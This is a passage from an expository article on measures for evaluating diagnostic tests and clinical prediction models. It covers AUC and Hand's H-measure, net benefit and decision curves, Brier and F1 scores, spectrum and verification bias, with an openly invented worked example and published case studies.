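His argument starts with a doctor who knows the cost ratio and picks the threshold that makes the loss smallest. If the costs are uncertain, one can give each cost ratio a weight and average the smallest losses. Hand showed that AUC is an average of this kind, in which the weights come from the scores that the classifier itself gave to the patients. For a calibrated method, with *s* for each patient's predicted probability, the relation is

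$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } L(s) \text{ over all patients}}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

In the invented example, the rule gives 820 patients a probability of 7.3% and 180 a probability of 77.8%, so its AUC depends only on the loss at those two thresholds. The model's AUC depends on the loss at four other thresholds.

| Method | Thresholds used, with share of the weight | Mean loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
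| Rule | 7.3% (82%), 77.8% (18%) | 0.056 | 0.825 |
| Model | 2.2% (50%), 15% (26%), 45% (12%), 80% (12%) | 0.036 | 0.887 |

In the AUC, half of the model's weight falls on a threshold at which one missed case is as bad as 44 false alarms. Most of the rule's weight falls where one missed case is as bad as 13 false alarms, and no doctor chose either figure. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. He argues that how bad it is to miss a disease depends on the disease and its treatment, not on which classifier missed it.

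His replacement, the *H-measure*, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default they follow the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), so they are highest at 50% and fall to zero at both ends. The H-measure is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's weighted loss to that of a classifier that cannot separate patients, and it runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). On the invented data the rule scores 0.48 and the model 0.42, although the model has the higher AUC.

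Hand describes the default curve as partly arbitrary and recommends that researchers who know more about the costs also use their own weights. For a disease that is worse to miss than to overtreat, he suggests a curve that peaks at a threshold of 25%. The choice of curve matters because the default gives less than a tenth of the total weight to thresholds between 5% and 20%. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand (2012) proposes moving the peak to the prevalence, to suit data in which one group is much larger than the other. Smits's objection to the Youden index applies here too, since the mix of patients again takes the place of a judgement about harm.

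Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. People may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of patients may not be the best on another. So they dropped the assumption. In their version, every cost ratio is equally likely, and the threshold is the score of a patient picked at random, with no regard to the costs. Both choices are the same for all classifiers, and the expected loss, on the scale of the error rate, is

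$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

A higher AUC therefore always means a lower expected loss. In the example, the model's loss is 0.376 and the rule's is 0.396. A perfect ranking would still have a loss of 0.34, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad.

The reply shows that AUC can be a coherent average of losses, but that average assumes a doctor who sets the threshold without considering what a mistake costs. A doctor who has considered the costs has no reason to accept it. Flach and colleagues make a stronger case about the H-measure. They show that it is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the *cost curve*, which plots the smallest loss against the cost ratio. They also argue that its Beta(2,2) weights are no less arbitrary than equal ones. With equal weights, a method's H-measure would be the discrimination part of its Brier score divided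 by the uncertainty. This ratio is 0.46 for the rule and 0.42 for the model.

Both sides agree that AUC is a sound measure of ranking, and ranking is sometimes what a clinic needs. If a hospital has a fixed number of intensive-care beds, it can't treat everyone above a threshold, and the best method is the one that puts the largest number of ill patients in the top places. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for this situation when the number of places isn't known in advance. If it is known, they show that counting the true cases among the patients chosen ranks the methods in the same order as a full cost calculation would. AUC becomes a problem when researchers use it to decide whether each patient should be treated, independently of the others.

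### Net benefit and the decision curve

*Net benefit* takes the loss at a single threshold and expresses it as a gain. Dividing *L*(*c*) by 1 − *c* makes the cost of a missed case exactly 1. Subtracting the result from the prevalence, which is the gain from finding every case without a false alarm, gives

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{L(c)}{1-c} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}$$

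The second form follows because the prevalence minus the share of patients whose disease is missed equals the share whose disease is found. A *decision curve*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. These are some points on the curves for the invented example.

| Strategy | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
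|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.100 |
| Model | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Measurement, frequency in each band | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| Treating everyone | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 | −0.600 |
| Treating no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. At a 5% threshold, the model finds 49 more cases than the rule among the 1,000 patients and raises 271 more false alarms. At this threshold, 19 false alarms offset one detected case, so the 271 extra false alarms offset about 14 of the 49 extra cases. That leaves a gain of 35 cases, or 0.035 per patient.

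The two curves cross at a threshold of about 17%, where one missed case is as bad as five false alarms. The model is better below that threshold, and the rule is better from there up to 73%. Above 73% the model is better again, but a threshold that high would mean that treating a healthy patient does nearly three times as much harm as treating an ill one does good. The two accuracy comparisons in the earlier table are points on the same curves, at thresholds of 50% and 20%, where the rule is better.

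At a 5% threshold, using the rule is worse than treating everyone without testing. Patients who test negative still have a 7.3% risk, which is above the doctor's threshold, so a negative result shouldn't reassure anyone. The rule's sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't show this. The third row gives another option, which is to read the same laboratory number in four bands. This does better than both the rule and the model at any threshold between about 7% and 30%, and it costs no more than the rule.

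A miscalibrated model loses net benefit even though its ranking of patients is intact. The distorted version of the model, which overstates every risk, has the same AUC as the original, 0.887. At a 5% threshold it flags all 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is the same as that of treating everyone, 0.158, compared with 0.173 for the original. At a 20% threshold its net benefit is 0.111, compared with 0.128 for the original.

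Recalibrating the ovarian tumour model ADNEX cut its accuracy by ten points but slightly raised its net benefit, from 0.443 to 0.444, at the surgeons' 10% threshold. These net benefits are calculated from counts given by Van Calster and colleagues. The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers, with about eight extra unnecessary operations for each, and a 10% threshold allows up to nine. Giving every woman the advanced operation had a net benefit of 0.428, only slightly lower than the model's, because almost half of these women had cancer and a model can add little at a 10% threshold.

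### Scenarios in which the Brier score picks the wrong test

Assel and colleagues argued against the Brier score in 2017 using a clinical example in which the right answer seems obvious. A surgeon must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a cancer. Removing them is fairly harmless, and leaving diseased nodes in place lets the cancer come back. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, so each has an AUC of 0.725.

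| Strategy | Brier score (coded 1 or 0) | Brier score (group frequencies) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treating everyone | 0.800 | – | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treating no one | 0.200 | – | 0 | 0 |

The surgeon should prefer the sensitive test, but the specific one has the better Brier score under either coding. The two tests have equal loss at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better below that threshold and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so four fifths of its weight falls where the specific test is better. A surgeon who thinks a missed diseased node is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary removal should use a threshold of 5%, so how the tests perform at 60% is irrelevant to the decision.

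Miscalibration also made the Brier score and net benefit rank models differently. Among models with the same AUC of 0.75, one that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than one that overestimated it (0.154 against 0.171), but a lower net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.148 against 0.158). The two measures also disagreed when prevalence was 70% and the treatment was harmful enough to justify an 80% threshold. The more sensitive of two tests then had the better Brier score, while the more specific one had the higher net benefit (0.44 against 0.39).

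Net benefit agreed with clinical sense in every scenario, but this supports the measure less than it seems to, because the scenarios define clinical sense by how bad each error is, and net benefit takes that same judgement as an input. Assel and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that clinical judgement is "hardwired" into the measure. They have used Brier scores while developing models and object only to relying on them to decide whether a test or model should be used in clinical practice.

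### Averaging over the thresholds that matter

Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but draw a different conclusion. Since the Brier score is an average over all thresholds, they propose averaging only over those that doctors consider reasonable. They move every predicted probability outside the chosen range to the nearest end of the range and calculate the Brier score as usual. They then do the same with the outcomes in place of the predictions, subtract the second result from the first, and divide by the width of the range.

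For a range of 5% to 20%, the invented model's two scores are 0.1439 and 0.1300. Their difference, divided by the range's width of 0.15, is 0.093. The rule with group frequencies gets 0.112, so the model is clearly better on this measure, although the rule has the better ordinary Brier score.

When Flores and colleagues reran the 2017 scenarios, the sensitive test scored 0.12 on this measure and the specific one 0.18, in agreement with the surgeon. The ranking matched that of net benefit at 5%, except for treating everyone, which is good at 5% but worthless at 20%, and the average includes both thresholds.

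They also tried the measure on a large American data set for predicting breast cancer. Guidelines differ on the level of risk at which to offer preventive tamoxifen, using thresholds of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They trained one boosted-tree model to focus on the 2% threshold and compared it with an ordinary boosted-tree model and two logistic regressions. The model focused on 2% had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) but the lowest loss across thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, by about 18%, so the choice of measure changes which model one would choose. None of the four models ranked women's risk well, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, so the example is better evidence about the measures than about how to predict breast cancer.

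One could also average net benefit itself over the same range. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, explain why this is awkward. They compare the decision curve with the *Brier curve*, which plots 2*L*(*c*) against the threshold and has the Brier score as the area beneath it. At any single threshold the two curves always agree on which method is better, because

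$$\text{net benefit} = \pi - \frac{\text{Brier loss}}{2(1-c)}$$

Net benefit and Brier loss can differ on how improvements at separate thresholds compare. In one example of 100 people, half of them ill, model B finds 10 more ill people than model A at a threshold of 10%, and correctly clears 10 more healthy people at a threshold of 90%. The Brier loss improves by 0.18 both times. Net benefit improves by 0.10 the first time and by 0.90 the second, because it is measured in units of one true positive, and at a 90% threshold a false positive counts as much as nine true positives.

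Which scale is right depends on what stays constant between patients. If curing the disease is worth 1 to everybody and the treatment has a burden *c* for the ill and the healthy alike, treating an ill person gains 1 − *c* and treating a healthy one loses *c*, which are the costs in the loss formula. Flores and colleagues make this argument for prostate cancer, where men may agree on the value of survival but disagree about living with the side effects. Net benefit instead fixes the gain from treating an ill person at 1, however much that person minds the treatment. The choice of scale has little practical effect for most diagnostic questions. The factor separating the two scales only falls from 0.95 to 0.80 as the threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and Millard and Flach themselves note that the discrepancy is small at the low thresholds common in medicine.

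They also suggest adding a line to the decision curve, the *upper envelope*, which shows the net benefit a model would have at each threshold if the best possible cutoff were applied to its predictions. The gap between the curve and the envelope is the net benefit that recalibration alone could recover. For the distorted model, the envelope is the original model's curve, and the gap at the 20% threshold is 0.017.

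### What net benefit takes for granted

Net benefit depends on the chosen threshold, and doctors may disagree about it, as they did about ADNEX. A decision curve shows net benefit across the whole range of thresholds they might choose. If one method has the higher net benefit throughout that range, they don't need to agree on a threshold. If the curves cross within the range, as they do in the invented example when the range includes 17%, neither method is better throughout, and the choice between them still depends on the threshold.

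The net benefit formula also assumes that the threshold is the only thing that varies between patients, which Assel and colleagues name as its main limitation. It treats two people with the same risk and the same preferences alike, even if treatment would help one less than the other, for instance because one is frail.

Net benefit also assumes that the doctor acts on the predicted probability as it stands. *Expected cost*, a related measure, instead uses whichever threshold gives the lowest total cost on the data. Van Calster and colleagues calculated it for ADNEX, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation. In theory the best threshold is then 10%, but on their patients it was 6% because the model underestimated the risk. That error lowers the model's net benefit at the 10% threshold, whereas expected cost compensates for it by using the 6% threshold.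 Net benefit is therefore the better measure of a model that a hospital will use without correction, while expected cost is closer to what the model could achieve after local adjustment.

The formula does not account for the burden of testing. In the invented example, the model's advantage at a 5% threshold is 35 cases per 1,000 patients, but if its inputs required a scan for every patient, the burden of scanning would offset part of that gain. The formula also assumes that the hospital can treat everyone the model flags, and that the share of ill patients is the same in the study and the clinic.

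### The 2025 guidance

The guidance from Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), assesses 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, as the Brier score is, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the costs of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

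Measures that count correct and incorrect labels, such as accuracy and balanced accuracy, are all improper at the thresholds doctors use, unless the threshold is 50% (for accuracy) or equal to the prevalence (for balanced accuracy). The partial AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve fail the second criterion because they account for costs only indirectly.

The guidance calls four things essential for any model meant for medical use: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Accuracy isn't among them, and sensitivity and specificity may appear only as description alongside the four. This is sound advice for comparing two models, but a comparison with a threshold rule should also include a line on the decision curve for the rule or the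 measurement it uses.

Vickers, who co-invented the decision curve, also co-wrote the 2017 article and this guidance, so the two aren't independent endorsements of net benefit. The algebra that connects net benefit to the other measures doesn't depend on endorsements, and Flores and colleagues reached the same formula while defending the Brier score.

### The F score

The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers call recall and precision. In terms of the four counts,

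$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 mentions of F scores in PubMed for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023. They tested the score on a cancer with a prevalence of 20%, where doctors would accept 10 to 20 biopsies to find one case, which means a risk threshold of 5% to 10%.

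| Sensitivity / specificity | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 90% | 0.116 | 0.111 | 60% |
| 90% / 60% | 0.163 | 0.144 | 51% |
| 95% / 50% | 0.169 | 0.146 | 48% |
| 99% / 47% | 0.176 | 0.151 | 48% |

The F1 score ranks the tests in the opposite order from net benefit. The test with the highest F1 score has the same net benefit as biopsying everyone at a 10% threshold (0.111) and a clearly lower one at 5%, where biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 0.158.

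The F score has a general version, in which a number β sets how much sensitivity matters relative to positive predictive value. Assel and Vickers tried values other than β = 1. With β = 2, the score still put two of the tests in the wrong order. With β = 3, it ranked all four correctly at a prevalence of 20%, but not at 12.5% with a 10% threshold. There the most sensitive test scored highest, although it needed 1,250 more biopsies than the test with 90% sensitivity to find 113 more cancers. That is 11 biopsies per extra cancer, just over the doctors' limit of 10. A value of β that works in one hospital can therefore fail in another where cancer is less common.

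Flagging an additional group of patients raises the F1 score only if the share of them who are ill is more than half the current score. Moving from the first test in the table to the second adds 30 biopsies per 100 people and finds six more cancers, a yield of 20%, which is at least twice what the doctors ask for. But F1 falls, because the first test has an F1 of 60% and the extra biopsies would need a yield above 30% to raise it. The required yield would be 37% for the invented rule, which has an F1 of 74%, and 34% for the model at its best threshold. The weight F1 gives to a false alarm therefore depends on how well the method already performs, which is the same fault that Hand found in AUC.

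## How the range of patients tested changes the ranking

Every comparison on the invented data so far has used the same 1,000 patients. A study with a different mix of patients could reverse the ranking of the rule and the model on the same measure, even if neither method changed.

### Easy patients and hard patients

A method's sensitivity and specificity, like prevalence, can vary between clinics because they depend on the range of patients tested. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) that a test can look falsely good unless the study includes a broad enough range of both diseased and healthy patients. One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel cancers release. Doctors greeted the test with optimism and later found it disappointing.

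Researchers now call this the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how it arises. Many diseases vary continuously from clearly absent to clearly present, and every test has some error. That error rarely changes the result for a patient whose true value is far from the cut-off, but it can easily put a patient close to the cut-off on the wrong side. A test's performance therefore depends on how many of the patients studied are close to the cut-off.

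In one simulation, each person had a true value, such as fasting glucose, and counted as diseased if it was 7 or above. Everyone was tested with an imperfect measurement of that value. The true values formed a single bell curve in one version, as they might in a general population, and two separate humps in another, as they might if researchers took patients from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity with the single curve, and 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity with the two humps.

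Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor reading two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other tested a general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance using the second's.

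*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review, describes the patients in such case-control studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites an analysis of 184 studies in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold compared with cohort designs. For the invented rule, tripling this ratio at the same specificity would raise the sensitivity from 70% to about 88%. Studies of learned models often have the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that data sets assembled by vendors may contain too many chest X-rays with obvious disease.

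Oh and Lopez-Jimenez (2021), in *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, measured how the range of patients affects a model that detects severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from electrocardiograms. The data came from 258,607 patients at the Mayo Clinic. One version of the model was trained to separate severe stenosis from everything else, and another to separate it from no stenosis, with milder cases left out. The second version had an AUC of 0.91 when tested only on clear-cut patients, those with severe stenosis or none. On the whole range of patients, its AUC was 0.86 and its specificity fell from 84% to 73%, while its sensitivity hardly changed. The version trained on the whole range had an AUC of 0.87, so most of the overestimate came from testing on clear-cut patients rather than training on them.

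### Inside and outside the borderline range

The spectrum effect may be stronger for one method than for the other. Patients near the cut-off are the hardest for the rule to classify. The invented model doesn't use the measurement, so the patients who are hardest for it to classify are partly different. This table splits the 1,000 patients into the two bands next to the cut-off and the two bands further away, with the model's threshold at 0.5.

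| Range | Method | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline (200 patients) | Rule | 45 of 81 | 35 of 119 | 0.556 | 0.706 | 64.5% |
| Borderline (200 patients) | Model | 45 of 81 | 14 of 119 | 0.556 | 0.882 | 75.0% |
| Outside it (800 patients) | Rule | 95 of 119 | 5 of 681 | 0.798 | 0.993 | 96.4% |
| Outside it (800 patients) | Model | 51 of 119 | 10 of 681 | 0.429 | 0.985 | 90.3% |

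In the borderline range the two methods find equally many cases, and the model raises fewer than half as many false alarms. Outside it the rule is better on both kinds of error. A method's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in the two ranges, weighted by the share *w* of patients who are borderline:

$$\text{accuracy} = w \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{borderline}} + (1-w) \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{outside}}$$

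With *w* = 0.2, the rule's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8 × 0.964 = 0.900 and the model's is 0.2 × 0.750 + 0.8 × 0.903 = 0.872. If each method kept its accuracy within each range, the model would be more accurate than the rule once more than about 37% of the patients were borderline. A specialist clinic could well exceed that share if family doctors refer only the doubtful cases.

The overall AUC is not an average of the AUCs for separate groups of patients. The measurement's AUC is 0.904 over all patients, 0.631 in the borderline range and 0.896 outside it. The overall figure is higher than both of the others because 43% of all pairs consist of one borderline patient and one from outside the range, and the measurement ranks about 95% of those pairs correctly. A study that enrolled only borderline patients would have none of these easy pairs and could make the measurement look nearly useless.

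Judging the measurement only on patients in this range would be unfair, because they are the patients it separates least well. The model can be tested the same way. It gives 120 patients a probability of 0.45, and 54 of them are ill. Among these patients its AUC is exactly 0.5, because it gives them all the same probability and so can't separate the ill from the well.

Two equally good tests can have very different AUCs when only some patients are included. Suppose tests A and B each return "high" for 60% of ill people, "middle" for 30% and "low" for 10%, with the shares reversed for healthy people, and make their errors independently. Each has an AUC of 0.825. Among the people whom A puts in the middle, A has an AUC of 0.5 and B still has 0.825. Among those whom B puts in the middle, the two AUCs are swapped.

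*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) describes a related bias in studies of risk models. Researchers often report the *net reclassification improvement* (NRI), which is the sum of two differences. The first is the share of people with the disease whom a new model moves to a higher risk category, minus the share it moves to a lower one. The second is the share of people without the disease whom it moves to a lower category, minus the share it moves to a higher one. If researchers calculate the NRI only for people whom the old model placed at intermediate risk, it can be large and statistically significant even when the new model is no better. A correction exists, but it requires data on people at all levels of risk.

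So the model's 75.0% against the rule's 64.5% is not evidence that the model is a better test. It does show that the model contains information the measurement lacks, which matters to a doctor who could use both.

### The rule first, the model for borderline patients

*Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing accuracy studies, distinguishes several roles for a new test, including replacing an existing test and following it as an add-on to improve the result. The role determines which patients to study. To justify replacing the rule, the model has to do well over the whole range of patients, but as an add-on it needs to help only those whose diagnosis the rule leaves in doubt.

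In the invented example, a laboratory could apply the rule to the 800 patients outside the borderline range and the model to the other 200.

| Strategy | Cases found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Accuracy | Patients who need the model's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 140 | 40 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Model alone, threshold 0.5 | 96 | 24 | 87.2% | 1,000 |
| Rule, then model for borderline patients | 140 | 19 | 92.1% | 200 |

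The combination finds as many cases as the rule with 21 fewer false alarms, so it is better however harmful a false alarm is. It also spares 800 patients any extra tests that the model requires. A single model fitted to both the measurement and the other information might do as well or better, but it would need every input for every patient.

Of the 60 cases the rule misses, 24 have values well below the cut-off, so the combination never applies the model to them and misses them too. For a doctor with a risk threshold of 20%, the combination has a net benefit of 0.135, which is higher than the rule's 0.130 but lower than the 0.145 from treating everyone in the top three bands. The model might regain its advantage with a lower threshold, but its calibration among borderline patients, 40.5% of whom are ill, would need checking first.

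*Integration of lipidomic and polygenic risk scores within contemporary clinical cardiovascular risk* applies this two-stage idea to heart disease and stroke. It starts with AusCVDRisk, a clinical risk score, and suggests reserving costly blood-fat profiles and genetic scores for people at intermediate risk, from 5% to just under 10%. Adding both gave an NRI of 0.080 across everyone and 0.305 in the intermediate group.

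The larger figure has two components, 0.382 for people who later had an event and −0.068 for those who didn't. Among 1,000 people at intermediate risk, if 75 will have an event, the new score moves a net 29 of those 75 up a category, and also a net 63 of the other 925. That is about two false alarms for each useful warning, a ratio the combined figure doesn't show. It may be acceptable for a preventive drug with few side effects. Some of the difference between 0.080 and 0.305 arises because the extra information is more useful for people at intermediate risk, but the bias Cook describes also widens the difference, so 0.080 is the safer guide to how much the new score improves on the old one.

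### When the rule decides who gets the reference test

Selection becomes more damaging when the rule itself determines who gets the reference test. Suppose only the 180 patients above the cut-off had the test. In those data the rule classifies everyone as positive, so its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. Any model that ranks these patients better than chance would have a higher AUC. The model would also get no credit for detecting any of the 60 cases the rule missed, since nobody would know those patients were ill. Such a study can show whether a model identifies the rule's false positives, but not which method is better.

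More often, some patients with negative results are also tested, but too few, which causes *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

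Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The usual correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, cancer was equally common in those who had a biopsy and those who didn't. That implies about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, roughly the reverse of the uncorrected figures.

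The correction is fragile because it depends heavily on the five cancers found after normal scans. If the biopsies had found two instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUC of 0.75 and only 10% of people had the reference test. The middle 95% of the corrected AUCs ran from 0.58 to 0.86.

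They found the same weakness in a published study of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test. Only 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy, and the corrected AUC for men under 60 was 0.86. That figure depended on no cancers having been missed among an estimated 2,300 men with very low PSA. Finding one cancer among the men in that group who had a biopsy would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78, and a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level suggests that the group had well over 100 cancers.

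The better remedy is to give the reference test to a random sample of patients with negative results, if the sample is large enough and the test is safe enough. For the invented rule, a random tenth of the 820 negatives would contain about six of the 60 missed cases. By chance it could easily contain three or nine, which would make the estimated sensitivity 82% or 61% instead of 70%.

### Choosing the range before seeing the results

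Reporting results by range is useful if researchers define the ranges by the measurement, which a doctor knows before deciding whether to consult a model. Results for a range defined by the model's output, or by the patients on whom the two methods disagree, address a different question. Researchers should also base the width of a range on something outside the study, such as how much the laboratory's result varies between repeat tests of the same sample, because that variation causes some of the errors near the cut-off.

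Researchers should also choose the ranges before they see the results. If two methods are each right about 75% of patients, with independent errors, and a researcher divides 200 patients into ten slices of 20, the difference in accuracy within one slice has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. On average, the model will be ahead by about 21 points in its most favourable slice, although the methods are equally good. A researcher who then calls that slice the "clinically relevant range" is reporting noise as a finding. Adjusting the edges of a single range until the gap looks largest is the same mistake, but harder to notice.

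Each range needs enough ill and enough healthy patients. With 81 ill patients in the invented borderline range, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 0.556 runs from about 0.45 to 0.66. A study of 90 patients with the same mix would have 18 borderline patients, seven of them ill, which is too few for a useful comparison. A paper should report the results for every range and each range's share of the patients, so that readers can recalculate the weighted average with the shares from their own clinic.

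Leaving out the borderline patients has the opposite effect from studying only them. In the invented data, it would raise the rule's accuracy from 90.0% to 96.4% and the model's from 87.2% to 90.3%. A dispute about an alarm for low blood pressure, discussed later, concerns this kind of omission.

### Depression in a curated set and in a full survey

*Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* (Salimi, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2026) used data from NHANES, a large American health survey. The reference standard was the PHQ-9, a depression symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with 5 or more counted as positive. The models used eight variables: age, sex, education, energy intake, fat intake, usual hours of sleep, trouble sleeping and daytime sleepiness.

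To build a training set, the researchers first dropped everyone with a score of 3, 4 or 5, about 20% of the 37,959 participants. They then used a preliminary "teacher" model to rank the remaining people by how confidently it could classify them, and kept up to 2,500 of the highest-ranked in each group. After removing outliers, they resampled to get exactly 2,500 in each group. They tested their main model, a boosted-tree program called LightGBM, on held-out members of this curated set and then on all 37,959 participants.

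| Measure | Curated test set | Full population |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.726 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.678 |
| Sensitivity | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.998 | 0.407 |
| Brier score | 0.000 | 0.282 |

Removing the middle scores can't explain a gap this large, because most of the population was still eligible. The teacher's ranking is the more likely cause. It selected people whose answers about sleep and other topics matched their questionnaire score, so the test set contained hardly anyone whom a model of this kind would get wrong. When the researchers left out the teacher and sampled by questionnaire score alone, the AUC in the full population was again 0.726, so the teacher's selection had not made the model any better at classifying the population.

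In the full population, the model also had worse accuracy and a worse Brier score than simply giving everyone the same prediction. Predicting no depression for everyone would be right for 75.2% of participants, against the model's 67.8%. Giving everyone the prevalence of 24.8% as a probability would have a Brier score of 0.186, against the model's 0.282. Part of the model's poor calibration probably comes from training on a set in which half the people were positive.

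A single question, whether the person has trouble sleeping, is also a fair comparator. Salimi and colleagues didn't test it as a rule, but its performance can be calculated from the counts in their table of participants. The question has a sensitivity of 0.466 and a specificity of 0.817, and it classifies 73.0% of participants correctly. The model has a higher balanced accuracy, at 0.671 compared with 0.642. This comparison would have been pointless on the curated set, where the model made almost no errors that a simpler method could avoid.

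The full population included the people used for training, which could inflate the model's measured performance, but a test on later survey years gave a similar AUC of 0.735. Even this moderate result is partly due to overlap between the predictors and the outcome, because the PHQ-9 itself asks about sleep. Without the three sleep questions, the AUC fell to 0.611. Salimi and colleagues report both sets of results and advise against clinical use without recalibration and outside validation.

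### A kidney rule that shares its data with the diagnosis

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury*, studied hospital patients in Taipei with raised creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The question was whether the kidneys had failed suddenly or had been weak for a long time. Doctors usually check earlier tests, and if creatinine has risen to more than 1.5 times its previous level, the injury is acute.

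Chen and colleagues trained seven models on 2,846 patients and tested them on 1,331 later ones, 334 of whom had acute kidney injury according to nephrologists who reviewed the records. The models used 26 features, including current creatinine, other blood results and vital signs, but no earlier test results. The researchers compared the models with a "computerized algorithm" and with the diagnosis in each patient's discharge summary. They made both comparisons on the full test set, on a balanced subset of 334 patients with the injury and 334 without, and on the 398 patients who had a creatinine result from the previous seven days.

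| Method | Measure | Full set (1,331) | Balanced (668) | Recent creatinine (398) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | F1 score | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Random forest | AUC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Computerized algorithm | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Discharge diagnosis | Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The algorithm is a threshold rule that diagnoses acute injury when the current creatinine value is more than 1.5 times an earlier one. When there is no earlier value, it assumes that the kidneys used to be normal and diagnoses acute injury. The nephrologists who set the reference diagnosis used the same creatinine history, the same factor of 1.5 and the same assumption about patients without earlier results. The main difference was that they looked first for a baseline from the previous seven days, while the algorithm looked first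 for one from the previous 90.

Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for the algorithm, which matches the average of its sensitivity (0.88) and specificity (0.99). This figure is an extreme case of incorporation bias because it measures how closely the algorithm agrees with doctors who apply nearly the same rule to the same numbers. A model without those numbers can't be expected to match it. The algorithm also labelled the training data, so the models learned to imitate it without its most important input. Their AUC of about 0.74 is best read as a measure of how well other information can substitute for a missing creatinine history.

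In the balanced subset, prevalence changed without much change in spectrum. The random forest's sensitivity stayed at 0.54 and its specificity at about 0.82, because the researchers had only removed some of the patients without acute injury. Its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.68, while its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.63. F1 rose because patients with acute injury made up a larger share of the subset. Chen and colleagues take the rise as a sign of what the models can learn once the imbalance is gone, but they hadn't retrained the models.

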